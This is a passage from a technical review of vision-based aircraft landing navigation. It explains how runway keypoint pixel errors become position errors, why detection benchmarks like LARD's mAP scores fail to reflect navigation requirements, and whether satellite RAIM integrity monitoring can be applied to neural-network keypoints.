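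The methods are also at different stages of deployment. In *Advanced RAIM*, Berz (2026) describes GPS RAIM as still an essential part of most air transport operations, and expects the first horizontal ARAIM service, using default parameters, in about 2026 and vertical service in about 2030. The receiver standard is behind that schedule. RTCA, the US body that writes such standards, plans to publish one covering both dual-frequency SBAS and horizontal ARAIM in June 2027, and is only considering vertical ARAIM for a later revision (*Terms of Reference*, 2026). ICAO has already published its dual-frequency SBAS standards, but the message that would carry ARAIM parameters on GPS was still going through the GPS change process in April, according to the FAA. Europe's SBAS, EGNOS, does not yet provide dual-frequency service.

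Four companies make Category I GBAS stations, but ICAO (2026) reported in August that installations had stalled in the last few years and that nobody was developing a ground station capable of GAST D. Its navigation panel is now working on a dual-frequency successor, GAST E, which ICAO expects to remain available even in severe ionospheric conditions.

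## How an error in the image becomes an error in position

A satellite receiver measures ranges, so its errors are already in metres, whereas a camera measures directions. If the network misplaces a runway corner by one pixel, the error is a small fixed angle. The resulting position error in metres depends on the distance to the runway, which coordinate is being estimated, and how accurately the camera's orientation is known.

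### The pinhole camera

The pinhole model treats a camera as a single point, the optical centre, through which light travels in straight lines to the sensor. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, consider it a good approximation for most lenses other than fisheyes. A point that lies a distance x ahead of the camera, y to the right of its axis and z below it appears at

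u = f y / x and v = f z / x

pixels to the right of the image centre and below it. The constant f is the focal length in pixels.

Bruvik and colleagues simulate a camera with a 25 mm lens and 3.4 µm pixels, so f is about 7,350 pixels. The image is 4,000 pixels wide and spans about 30°. Their runway is 50 m wide and 3 km long, with a keypoint at each corner. Suppose an aircraft approaches this runway on a 3° path that crosses the threshold at 15 m, with the camera level and pointing along the runway. The aircraft is then 120 m high at 2 km from the threshold and 67 m high at 1 km.

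Let d be the distance to the threshold, c the aircraft's offset to the right of the centre line, and h its height. The midpoint between the two near corners appears at u = −fc/d and v = fh/d. For a given d, a one-pixel error in u changes the calculated offset by d/f metres, and a one-pixel error in v changes the height by the same amount. This is 0.14 m at 1 km and 0.27 m at 2 km. With a wider lens, the same pixel error causes a larger position error. The virtual cameras in *PASS*, a simulator of precision approaches (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), have a focal length of about 960 pixels, so a one-pixel error at 2 km changes the offset or height by 2.1 m.

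The distance itself is harder to get. A single camera has to infer it from the apparent size of something whose true size is in the database. A runway of width W appears w = fW/d pixels wide, so d = fW/w, and a small error δw in the apparent width causes a range error of

δd ≈ (d² / fW) δw.

At 1 km the runway is 368 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel shifts the range by 2.7 m. At 2 km it is 184 pixels wide, and the same error shifts the range by 11 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the shift because one pixel becomes twice as large a fraction of the runway's width, and the range error is that fraction of twice the distance. The shift is also larger for narrower runways. Among the airports in the PASS dataset, a one-pixel error at 2 km would shift the range by 18 m for a 30 m wide runway at Mykonos and by 9 m for a 61 m wide runway at Los Angeles.

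These formulas hold for small errors. At 5 km the runway is only 74 pixels wide. If the network's estimate of that width is ten pixels too narrow, the calculated range is 790 m too long, and if it is ten pixels too wide, the range is 600 m too short.

### From keypoint covariance to pose covariance

A solver fits all the corners at once and may also have to find the camera's attitude (yaw, pitch and roll). Working out how the corner errors combine requires the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix J that lists how far each pixel coordinate moves for a small change in each pose coordinate. The table gives the entries for the right-hand near corner at 2 km.

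| Change in pose | Corner moves sideways | Corner moves vertically |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m closer | 0.05 px right | 0.22 px down |
| 1 m to the right | 3.7 px left | 0 |
| 1 m higher | 0 | 3.7 px down |
| Yaw 0.1° right | 12.8 px left | almost 0 |
| Pitch 0.1° up | almost 0 | 12.9 px down |
| Roll 0.1° right | 0.8 px right | 0.2 px up |

If the keypoint errors have covariance matrix Σ, a first-order calculation gives the covariance of the pose as

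Σ_pose = (Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J)⁻¹.

A pose coordinate has a small variance if changing it moves the corners a long way, unless some combination of the other coordinates moves them in nearly the same way. The next table applies the formula to all four corners, assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of one pixel in each image coordinate. Every entry is proportional to the pixel error, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports sub-pixel precision for its network.

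| Standard deviation of | 1 km, attitude supplied | 1 km, attitude estimated | 2 km, attitude supplied | 2 km, attitude estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track position | 0.09 m | 0.31 m | 0.18 m | 0.97 m |
| Height | 0.24 m | 0.37 m | 0.60 m | 1.35 m |
| Along-track position | 3.4 m | 3.8 m | 10.5 m | 15.2 m |

When the attitude is supplied, height is less certain than cross-track position, because an error in range changes the calculated height but changes the calculated cross-track position only away from the centre line. The landing cone that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) define for *LARD*, a dataset of runway images, extends 4° to either side of the centre line. At the edge of the cone, 11 m of range error adds 0.8 m of cross-track error.

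Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) compared the first-order formula with two sampling methods in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*. The formula was about a hundred times faster and usually as good, but overconfident in some cases. They also warn that the solution becomes very sensitive to pixel errors at low altitude, although standard solvers generally work if the aircraft is at least 1° above the runway plane. Below that angle, the near and far ends of the runway almost merge in the image.

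The formula has done less well on real approaches. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added pixel uncertainties to an Airbus landing network. These closely matched the network's pixel errors, but the position uncertainties derived from them matched its position errors less closely. The researchers attribute this to the linear approximation at long range and to camera calibration errors, which the formula ignores.

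### Position and attitude errors that look alike

When the aircraft faces the runway head on, several different movements change the image in almost the same way. Yawing 0.1° to the right moves every corner of the runway 13 pixels to the left. Moving the aircraft 3.5 m to the right also moves the near corners, 2 km away, 13 pixels to the left. Only the far corners, 5 km away, show the difference, because the yaw moves them 13 pixels and the sideways movement moves them 5.

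Pitch, height and distance are similarly hard to tell apart. Pitching up by 0.1° moves the near corners as far down the image as climbing 3.5 m does. Flying 10 m closer moves them down by 2.2 pixels and outwards by only half a pixel each. Pitching up by 0.017° would move them down by the same amount, so the half-pixel spread is the only difference between the two at the near corners.

Roll shifts the runway sideways in the image because the runway lies below the image centre. The equivalent cross-track error is the height times the tangent of the roll angle. *Rudder Augmented Trajectory Correction for Small UAV to Minimize Lateral Image Errors* (2017) finds the same relation for a drone with a fixed survey camera. For a roll of 0.1° at a height of 120 m, the error is only 0.2 m, but roll estimates from the image are imprecise. With one-pixel noise at 2 km, the standard deviation of the roll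 estimate is 0.4°, which causes most of the 0.97 m of cross-track error in the table.

An aircraft's inertial reference system already supplies attitude from its gyroscopes and accelerometers. Klushyn and colleagues describe a version of their solver that uses this attitude and solves only for position, which needs as few as two keypoints. The table suggests a large benefit if the supplied attitude is exact. A yaw error of 0.1° at 2 km gives a cross-track error of 3.5 m when position is computed from the near corners. A fit that weights all four corners equally gives 4.2 m, because a 13-pixel shift represents more metres at the far end.

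A pitch error is worse because it shifts the near and far corners down by the same amount, and a solver with a fixed attitude can only fit this shift by placing the aircraft higher and farther back. In the same four-corner fit, 0.1° of pitch error produces about 8 m of height error and 76 m of along-track error.

At 2 km, supplying the attitude gives a more accurate cross-track position than estimating it only if the yaw error is below about 0.02°. The inertial attitude can instead be treated as one more measurement, with its own uncertainty, so that the fit weighs it against the corners. Bruvik and colleagues found that supplying the attitude cut their position protection levels roughly tenfold, but they treated it as exact, so the smaller levels leave out attitude error, which may be the largest error. Other sensors can also help to distinguish poses that look alike in the image. The landing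 system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) uses barometric height to improve its estimates of orientation, altitude and lateral deviation.

### Along-track error and the glide path

The correct height on a glide path depends on the distance to the runway, so an along-track error can become a vertical guidance error. On a 3-degree path the conversion factor is tan 3°, or 0.052. An along-track error of 100 m corresponds to a height error of 5.2 m, and the 11 m along-track error from a one-pixel error in width at 2 km corresponds to 0.57 m.

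The choice of origin matters for the same reason. LARD measures distance from the aiming point, 300 m beyond the threshold, but Bruvik and colleagues measure it from the threshold. Software that confused the two would misplace the glide path by 16 m vertically.

If the height and distance come from the same image, most of the error in the calculated deviation from the glide path cancels. Suppose the runway looks one pixel too narrow at 2 km. The solver places the aircraft 11 m too far back, and because it multiplies the measured angle by this longer distance, it also places the aircraft 0.65 m too high. The glide path is 0.57 m higher 11 m farther back, so the calculated deviation is wrong by only 0.08 m. The errors nearly cancel because the estimate moves along the line of sight to the threshold, which has nearly the same slope as the glide path.

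Height and distance errors also partly cancel in the four-corner fit. At 2 km with the attitude supplied, the standard deviation is 0.60 m for height but 0.18 m for deviation from the glide path. A developer who reports height and distance errors separately will therefore make the guidance look worse than it is. The errors no longer cancel if another instrument supplies the height and the camera supplies only the distance. Cancellation also does little to reduce the effect of a pitch error, which leaves more than 4 m of the 8 m as a deviation from the path.

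### Comparison with ILS

ILS errors are also angular, so the position errors they cause also shrink as the aircraft approaches. In *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues use this similarity. They calculate the aircraft's angle from reference points near the runway to convert a position estimate into the two deviations that an ILS receiver would output, then feed these deviations to an existing type of autopilot.

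However, the angles converge at different places. The localizer's converges at its antenna, beyond the far end of the runway. If the antenna is 300 m beyond the end of the 3 km runway, a beam error of 0.1° causes a cross-track error of 9.2 m at 2 km before the threshold and 5.8 m at the threshold. A camera's angle converges at whatever feature it is measuring. With a yaw error of 0.1°, the cross-track error from the near corners falls from 3.5 m at 2 km to 0.2 m at 100 m. At about that point the near corners drop out of the bottom of the image, if the camera is level. The far corners are still 3 km away, and if the system uses only those, the same yaw error causes a cross-track error of 5 m. The system would need other markings along the runway to avoid this jump, which would come when the aircraft is only 20 m above the ground.

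A camera has the most difficulty meeting a limit in metres, such as those for satellite navigation, at the start of the approach. ILS tolerances in microamps suit a camera better because they correspond to angles, so the error they allow in metres shrinks as the aircraft approaches the runway. But they were written for a beam fixed to the ground, and a camera's angles also depend on the aircraft's attitude.

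Kraïem and colleagues tested their system on simulated landings of a Boeing 747 at Toulouse. The system detects the runway centre line and combines this with other sensor data in a Kalman filter, which updates a prediction of the aircraft's motion with each new measurement. In clear conditions, the lateral error averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the vertical error averaged 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. This difference is to be expected, because a centre line seen from directly above looks the same from any height. In darker images, errors far from the runway reached nearly 2 m.

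### Lateral or radial horizontal error

"Horizontal error" can mean the lateral error, measured across the approach track, or the radial error, measured in any horizontal direction. GBAS receivers compute a protection level for the lateral error, and SBAS receivers compute one for the radial error. The choice makes a modest difference for satellite navigation, because position errors are usually similar in size along and across the track. For the camera at 2 km, with the attitude supplied, the standard deviation is 0.18 m across the track and 10.5 m along it, so the radial error is almost sixty times the lateral error.

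With one-pixel noise and no faults, the example camera would fail a radial version of ICAO's 16 m horizontal accuracy requirement beyond about 1.7 km. It would pass a lateral version with a margin of more than 15 m.

The lateral definition is reasonable for a straight approach, because ILS has no along-track requirement and an aircraft 10 m farther back than estimated is still lined up with the runway. However, the vertical figure must then include the along-track error, expressed as an error relative to the glide path, or neither limit would cover it. The lateral definition would also be inadequate if another function used the distance directly, for example to start the flare.

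### Survey, calibration and timing

Even with perfect keypoints, the position can be wrong if the solver uses the wrong runway coordinates or camera model. These errors mostly persist from one image to the next, so averaging does not remove them.

If a survey places the whole runway 1 m too far east, the calculated position on the Earth is also wrong by 1 m. Guidance towards the runway stays correct because the camera measures position relative to the runway, but the calculated position will differ from a satellite receiver's. Errors in the runway's shape are more harmful. If the database gives a width of 50 m but the network locates the edges of a strip 49 m wide, every range inferred from width is 2% too long, or 40 m at 2 km. This mismatch could arise if one uses the pavement edge and the other a painted line.

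Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction in PASS. Changing only the stored runway coordinates injects a fault, whereas changing the rendered runway to match them creates another airport. Small survey errors can instead be included in the keypoint covariance. An error of 0.2 m in a corner's position is equivalent to 0.7 pixels at 2 km and 15 pixels at 100 m, so it may become the dominant error near the runway.

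Calibration estimates the focal length, the principal point (where the optical axis meets the image) and the lens distortion, usually from pictures of a checkerboard. A 0.1% error in focal length changes the range inferred from width by 0.1%, or 2 m at 2 km. An error in the principal point shifts every keypoint equally and has the same effect as a small attitude error.

PASS illustrates how hard it is to judge a calibration from its residuals. Zhu and colleagues calibrated their virtual cameras as if they were real and obtained a mean residual of 0.54 pixels. For one camera, the estimated principal point was 3 pixels to the right of the image centre. A rendered image normally has its principal point exactly at the centre, so this offset is probably an estimation error. At their focal length, it corresponds to an angular error of 0.18°, which causes a sideways position error of 6 m at 2 km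 unless the estimated mounting angle compensates for it.

Lens distortion curves lines that the pinhole model would keep straight, mainly towards the edges of the image. The leading term in the usual distortion model displaces a point by k f r³ pixels, where k is a property of the lens and r is the distance from the image centre divided by f. A runway near the centre is hardly affected. But in a crosswind the aircraft may point 10° away from its direction of travel, which moves the runway well off centre. If k is 0.1, the uncorrected sideways shift is then about 4.5 pixels, or 1.2 m at 2 km. These errors would therefore vary with the wind, and a test in calm weather would not reveal them.

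The camera's mounting angle on the airframe also needs calibrating. An error of 0.1° in this angle causes a position error of 3.5 m at 2 km, the same as an attitude error of that size. *Scene-agnostic ALS boresight self-calibration* (2026), which concerns airborne laser scanners, explains that the average attitude error during calibration becomes part of the estimated mounting angle, and that inertial systems corrected by satellite navigation are less accurate in heading than in the other angles. For a landing camera, heading is the angle whose error translates directly into cross-track error.

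*Integrity of Visual Navigation* includes a separate bias in each keypoint measurement to account for the error that remains after calibration, and says that integrity monitoring usually cannot ignore this bias. For air taxis, *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) proposes checking the calibrated camera against markers at known positions, recalibrating it if the errors are too large, and otherwise including the remaining uncertainty in the protection level.

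The aircraft also moves while the image is being processed. On a data-centre graphics processor, the smaller of the two YOLO-NAS networks that Klushyn and colleagues timed needs 24 milliseconds per image, including its uncertainty estimates. At 135 knots the aircraft covers 1.7 m in that time, and a total delay of 100 milliseconds would cause a position error of 7 m along the track and 0.4 m in height. The filter in *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* allows for the delay by applying each measurement to the moment when the camera took the image.

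A mismatch between the camera's and inertial system's clocks is more dangerous than the delay itself. If the aircraft is yawing at 2° per second and the attitude is 50 milliseconds older than the image, the solver's yaw input is wrong by 0.1°, which again produces a position error of 3.5 m at 2 km. The error disappears in steady flight and returns with each gust or turn.

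## Why computer vision scores do not show navigation performance

Approach limits are set in metres and seconds, but researchers usually score runway detection networks in pixels. They compare the network's output with a label marking the true runway, then average the agreement over thousands of test images. These scores help researchers choose between detectors, because a network must find the runway before it can supply a position. They are much less useful for judging whether an aircraft could safely follow that position.

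### How the scores work

Many networks first draw a box around the runway. **Intersection over union** (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

**Average precision** (AP) summarises many detections. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. Precision is the fraction of detections that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true runways found. The tester ranks the detections by the network's confidence and works down the list, plotting precision against recall. AP is the area under this curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the types of object, so it equals AP if runways are the only type.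 mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the stricter mAP50:95 averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

For keypoints, the simplest score is the **mean pixel error**, the average distance in the image between predicted and true keypoints. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) instead uses object keypoint similarity, which scores each keypoint as exp(−e²/(2s²κ²)) and averages the scores over the keypoints inside the image. Here e is the pixel error, s² is the area of the runway's box and κ sets the tolerance. AP is then calculated as before, with this similarity in place of IoU.

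All of these scores lose information about distance. If a box of width w is shifted sideways by b, its IoU is (w − b)/(w + b), so an IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts shifts of up to a third of the width. For a 50 m wide runway seen head-on, that is 17 m at the runway threshold, whether the aircraft is 5 km or 500 m away. Category III allows about 16 m for all lateral errors combined. An IoU threshold of 0.75 accepts 7 m, and 0.95 accepts 1.3 m.

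Mean pixel error does not show position error in metres, because a pixel represents more metres when the runway is farther away. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) renders images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, so one pixel corresponds to 0.3 m at 280 m and 6.8 m at 6 km. The average therefore depends on how many distant images the test set contains.

Computer vision scores barely reflect rare large errors. If 9,999 images have an error of 1 pixel and one has an error of 500 pixels, the mean error is 1.05 pixels. In AP, a box that narrowly misses the IoU threshold counts the same as a box around a taxiway instead of the runway. Fritsch and colleagues use keypoint similarity in training as well as for scoring, and note that very large errors then influence the network less than small ones. This makes training more stable, but the integrity requirement is mostly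 about those very large errors.

The scores also don't show whether the system can detect its own errors. AP uses confidence only for ranking, so halving every confidence value would leave the score unchanged. A navigation system needs a value it can compare with an alarm threshold. Zouzou and colleagues warn that a detector's confidence often over- or underestimates its true uncertainty.

### Two detectors with the same overlap

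The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Suppose an aircraft on the glide path is 2 km from the 50 m wide, 3 km long runway used earlier, with a level LARD 2.0-type camera. The runway's bounding box is 22 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Detector A places all four corners 1.7 pixels too low, an error along the runway towards the aircraft. Detector B places them 1.2 pixels too far right, an error across the runway. For each detector, a solver receives the exact attitude and fits the aircraft's position to the four corners.

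| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Height error | 9.5 m | 0 |
| Along-track error | 87 m | 0 |
| Error in deviation from the glide path | 5 m | 0 |
| Cross-track error | 0 | 3.2 m |

B's error is well inside the 16 m horizontal accuracy limit for Category I. A's height error is close to the strictest alert limit of 10 m. The along-track error cancels part of it, but the remaining 5 m still exceeds the stricter accuracy limit of 4 m. Mean pixel error would not reliably distinguish A from B either. If B's corners were also wrong by 1.7 pixels, its mean pixel error would equal A's, but its height error would still be zero.

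### LARD and its benchmark scores

*LARD*, the 2023 dataset, has 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways, rendered from Google Earth. For testing, it has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. The main task assumes clear daylight and a fully visible runway, and the labels give the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. The paper sets no metric and reports no baseline scores.

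The researchers chose corners partly because labelling them requires no camera information, which the videos lacked. The real frames therefore come with a time to landing but no aircraft position, so nobody can use them to measure a navigation error in metres.

Other groups have since scored detectors on LARD. Zouzou and colleagues obtained an mAP50:95 of 0.97 with one network and 0.94 with another on synthetic validation images. These images apparently came from the same pool as the training images, so the training set probably included the same runways. *YOLO-RWY* (2024) reports an mAP50:95 of 0.760 on the synthetic test set, whose airports are not in the training set. It reports 0.611 on ordinary real images and 0.413 on difficult ones.

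Scores fall steeply with distance, which those averages do not show. On ordinary real images taken 80 to 160 seconds before landing, the *YOLO-RWY* design scored 683% higher than a standard detector. Since no score can exceed 1, the standard detector must have scored below 0.13 on those images, compared with 0.586 on ordinary real images overall.

A detector can also score highly while making errors that affect the next stage. Many systems crop the image to the detected box before looking for the runway's corners, so the box must contain the whole runway. On the LARD test set, Zouzou and colleagues' two networks scored 97% and 98% by the usual rule. When a box also had to contain the whole true box to count as correct, the scores fell to about 1%. Enlarging the boxes with conformal prediction, a statistical method, recovered much of the loss.

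### LARD 2.0 and errors in metres

The 2026 dataset is much larger, with about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. It covers 260 airports, many with several runways. For each runway and image source, Bougacha and colleagues drew ten random poses in each of three distance segments between 6,000 m and 280 m from the threshold. They discarded unusable images and reserved about half of the airports for testing. They also measured the runway corners separately in each source, because an error of a few metres in a corner would make the labels unusable.

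The benchmark covers only the first stage, drawing a bounding box around the runway. A YOLOv8 detector trained on runways within the operating domain reached an mAP of 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but 0.812 at 0.75 and 0.697 averaged over all ten thresholds. It returned 80,002 detections for 53,610 runways, so at least 26,000 matched no runway in the domain. About 4,600 of these were real runways just outside it. AP remains high because extra detections barely lower it if they have lower confidence than the correct ones. An aircraft's system would have to use one fixed confidence threshold, and AP does not measure how many false detections would pass it.

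Bougacha and colleagues also define an extended score, which includes whichever of the borderline runways give the detector its best result. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but a system in flight can't select its runways after the results are known. Neither score depends on which runway the aircraft is supposed to land on, so a perfect box around a parallel runway counts as correct if the aircraft is also within that runway's approach cone.

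Theau and Ducoffe (2026) calculated positions in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. They trained a YOLOv8 keypoint network on LARD 2.0 and passed the runway corners it predicted to a standard pose solver. Across 1,000 images, the median position error was 201 m, or 5.9% of the distance. When they gave the solver the labelled corners instead, the median error was still 70 m.

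Errors of less than a pixel can produce range errors this large. The percentages correspond to a typical distance of a little over 3 km, where a 50 m runway is about 13 pixels wide in these images. If the network makes the runway 0.8 pixels too narrow, the range is wrong by about 200 m, but a box with no other error still has an IoU of 0.94. An error of 0.3 pixels is enough to cause a 70 m range error, so rounding in the labels could account for much of the error with labelled corners.

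Even a result in metres can be hard to compare with the requirements. Theau and Ducoffe's 201 m is the straight-line distance between the true and estimated positions. If most of it lies along the track, the guidance error may be modest, but the same total could include a dangerous height error. In their tests of camera roll and contrast, they treat errors of up to 1,000 m as safe, although the horizontal alert limit is 40 m. They also record an error of 5,000 m whenever the network fails to find the four corners, although in navigation terms that failure is a loss of continuity, not of integrity.

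Bruvik and colleagues report a protection level in metres for each axis, which is closer to what an approach requires than a computer vision score. In their simulations at 1 km, the along-track protection level fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with twenty.

Close to the runway, there may be too few keypoints to calculate a pose. Fritsch and colleagues tested their keypoint network on 683 real images from 38 approaches, including some taken after the near corners had left the frame. Its AP was 48%, which can't be compared with the 97% for boxes because the tolerances differ. It located at least three corners acceptably in only 71% of the images. When the network also predicted the runway's edges and centre line, 99% of the images had at least three usable features, but the keypoint AP barely changed. A pose requires at least three features, but three do not guarantee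 one, and Fritsch and colleagues say they did not test pose error.

### Prediction error and system failure

Even a test that reported the position error for every image might not identify the cases that end badly, because the aircraft moves in response to each estimate, which changes what the camera records next.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) tested whether a neural network's error on a single image predicts whether an aircraft will leave the runway. They simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s, steered by a simple controller that used the network's estimates of heading and distance from the centre line. For each starting position and heading, they calculated whether the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds, then compared the result with the network's error on the image from that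 starting point.

The size of the network's error was a poor predictor of whether the aircraft would stay on the runway. The aircraft recovered from some starting points despite large errors, but ran off the runway from others where the error was small. Changing the error threshold did not solve the problem. Disagreement among five separately trained networks was no better as a predictor, because in some places they agreed on a wrong answer.

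One failure suggests why. In the morning, the network mistook a side marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft towards it. At night, the marking was too dim to cause this error, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. A controller can keep an aircraft on course despite errors that vary from image to image, but it will steer off course if the same error persists. The images did contain useful warning signs. A classifier that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on the eventual outcomes identified 98% of the dangerous images in evening light, even though its training had not included that lighting.

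Studies of cars and drones point the same way:

- Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker correlation between prediction error and simulated driving than earlier studies had.
- In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), prediction error correlated moderately with failure rate (0.56), but the five disturbances with the largest errors included none of the five that caused the most failures.
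- For drones, *AirPlayground* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between average position error and one measure of flight outcome, but 0.51 for errors in yaw direction.

Some offline tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between position error and driving performance, but a composite driving score had a correlation of 0.90 with performance across only eight systems. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision, because AP treats all errors equally.

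The correlations come from taxiing and driving, so they may not hold for approaches. The aviation requirements already address part of the problem. An alert limit combined with a time-to-alert accounts for how long an error lasts, and the Category III touchdown limits apply to where the aircraft lands.

### Measurements that match the requirements

LARD 2.0's synthetic images come with known camera poses, so a developer could already use them to measure how accuracy varies with distance. The other measurements in the table need a complete system, and all but availability also need whole approaches recorded in time order. LARD 2.0's random poses do not form continuous approaches, and a detector without an alarm has no false-alarm rate or delay to alert. The number of approaches needed to measure a very small integrity risk is a separate problem.

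| Requirement | Measurement that would test it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% error in metres, by distance band, for cross-track position and deviation from the glide path, in the worst permitted conditions | Images with an independent record of the aircraft's position |
| Integrity risk | Fraction of approaches with an error beyond the alert limit and no alert within the time-to-alert | Whole approaches with true positions and the alarm running |
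| Time-to-alert | Longest delay between the error crossing the alert limit and the alert | Time-stamped approaches that include real or injected faults |
| Continuity risk | False alarms and other losses of guidance per 15 s, on approaches that began with guidance | Whole approaches at the alarm threshold used for the integrity test |
| Availability | Fraction of time in which the system can be used for the intended approach | Long records of light, weather and runway condition at the airports served |

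## The view that satellite integrity monitoring carries over to runway keypoints

In flight, a vision system needs an error bound that the aircraft can compute from the image alone. Researchers at Stanford University and A³, an Airbus company in California, argue that satellite navigation already has a method for this, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A keypoint, like a satellite, is a source of measurements at a known location, and because the runway's shape is fixed, the aircraft can check the keypoints against one another. It could therefore apply RAIM almost unchanged to a neural network's output.

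The proposal has a lot in its favour. RAIM does not depend on how a measurement was made, and the only thing Bruvik and colleagues assume about the network is that it supplies a location and an uncertainty for each keypoint. The monitor uses ordinary least squares, which engineers can check by conventional means. It outputs a bound in metres with a stated probability, which the aircraft can compare with an alert limit. The method also derives a very small risk from two larger ones, each of which would be much easier to demonstrate. If one image in 2,500 contains a faulty keypoint and the monitor misses one dangerous fault in 80, an undetected dangerous fault occurs in one image in 200,000.

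The idea predates the current networks. *An Integrity Framework for Image-Based Navigation Systems* (Larson, 2010) analysed integrity for pairs of pixel measurements and found that knowing the attitude helped significantly. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) added visual landmarks to GPS RAIM as "pseudo-satellites", because too few real satellites may be visible on approach. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* says that integrity monitoring for vision is still relatively limited and that many of the existing methods are adapted from RAIM.

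| | GPS RAIM | Runway keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Each source supplies | One range | Two pixel coordinates |
| Unknowns | Three position coordinates and the clock error | Three position coordinates, plus three attitude angles unless another instrument supplies them |
| Spare measurements from n sources | n − 4 | 2n − 6, or 2n − 3 with the attitude supplied |
| Source of the noise figure | Error models for the satellites and receiver | The network, separately for each image |
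| Typical fault | A satellite clock jump | A misidentified corner or runway edge |
| Record of past faults | Years of satellite tracking | None |

### Testing whether the corners agree

Four corners give eight measurements for the six unknowns of a full pose, so two are spare. Any four corners in an image could be a view of some parallelogram, and the two spare measurements check whether that parallelogram has right angles and the runway's ratio of length to width.

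Valentin and colleagues built the detection half of the method in 2025. Their network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop around the runway. For each corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores, converts them into probabilities and uses these to compute an average location, which can fall between grid cells. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. The training penalises large errors, and does so more heavily when the stated uncertainty is small.

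The researchers used 10,093 images from *LARD* for training and 1,261 for validation. The mean error was 0.8 pixels with the smallest of three standard image networks and 0.5 with the most accurate. The same three networks with a conventional output layer had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. All the models were fast enough, processing 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

Two details of the set-up make these errors look smaller than they might be in service. If a runway was too large for the crop, the researchers halved the image's resolution until the runway fitted. A runway 800 pixels long would need two halvings, so an error of half a pixel in the crop would be two pixels in the original. They also chose the validation images at random from LARD's synthetic training set, which has about 450 images of each runway in clear daylight, so the images used for training almost certainly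 included every validation runway.

The stated uncertainties were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use, which would make them fully calibrated on the validation set. Klushyn and colleagues give some independent support for calibrating this kind of network. Their Gaussian error model fitted landing images substantially better than their other data. They attribute this partly to the limited range of views and partly to how few keypoints were hidden.

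The integrity check is the RAIM residual test, with each pixel mismatch divided by the standard deviation the network outputs for it. Without a fault, the sum of the squared ratios follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the monitor should raise an alarm when the sum is far into the upper tail. The probability of exceeding s without a fault is exp(−s/2), so a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ puts the threshold at s = 23. The rule printed in the paper's algorithm appears to be inverted, since it would reject the best fits.

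The 20% correction has a large effect on the false-alarm rate. If the true standard deviations are 1.2 times the stated ones, s increases by a factor of 1.44 and crosses the threshold in about one image in 3,000 instead of one in 100,000. Widening the stated uncertainties restores the false-alarm rate, but it also lets larger faults go undetected.

To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues started from an image in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They recreated this mismatch on all the validation images and compared the resulting sums with those from the unaltered predictions. The two sets of sums were clearly separate, so the monitor could reliably detect the fault on these images.

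That result may not hold for every runway and distance. An example is the 3 km runway and long-lens camera used earlier, with the aircraft at 2 km and one-pixel noise. Moving the far end of the runway 184 m closer shifts its corners about 7 pixels down the image and 1.4 pixels outwards. If the solver also estimates attitude, it can fit nearly all of this shift by placing the aircraft about 3.5 m lower with its nose 0.09° higher. By a first-order calculation, the monitor would then raise an alarm less than 1% of the time. If the attitude is supplied, the solver can't make that adjustment, and the monitor would detect the fault about 90% of the time.

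In this case the missed fault would do little harm, since a height error of 3.5 m is well within the alert limit. Integrity depends on how large a position error the monitor can miss, so the detection rate alone is not enough to judge it.

### From a passed test to a protection level

Bruvik and colleagues supplied that second half in 2026. Their algorithm runs after an image has passed the residual test and computes a separate protection level for each coordinate of the pose. With four corners, one-pixel noise, the full pose to estimate, and their chosen budgets of 10⁻⁵ each for integrity and false alarms, it works as follows:

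1. **List the faults.** A fault can displace a keypoint by any amount in any direction. The monitor can cover a fault only if the remaining keypoints still determine the pose. Three corners supply six measurements for six unknowns, which is just enough, so the list contains the four single-corner faults and no pairs.
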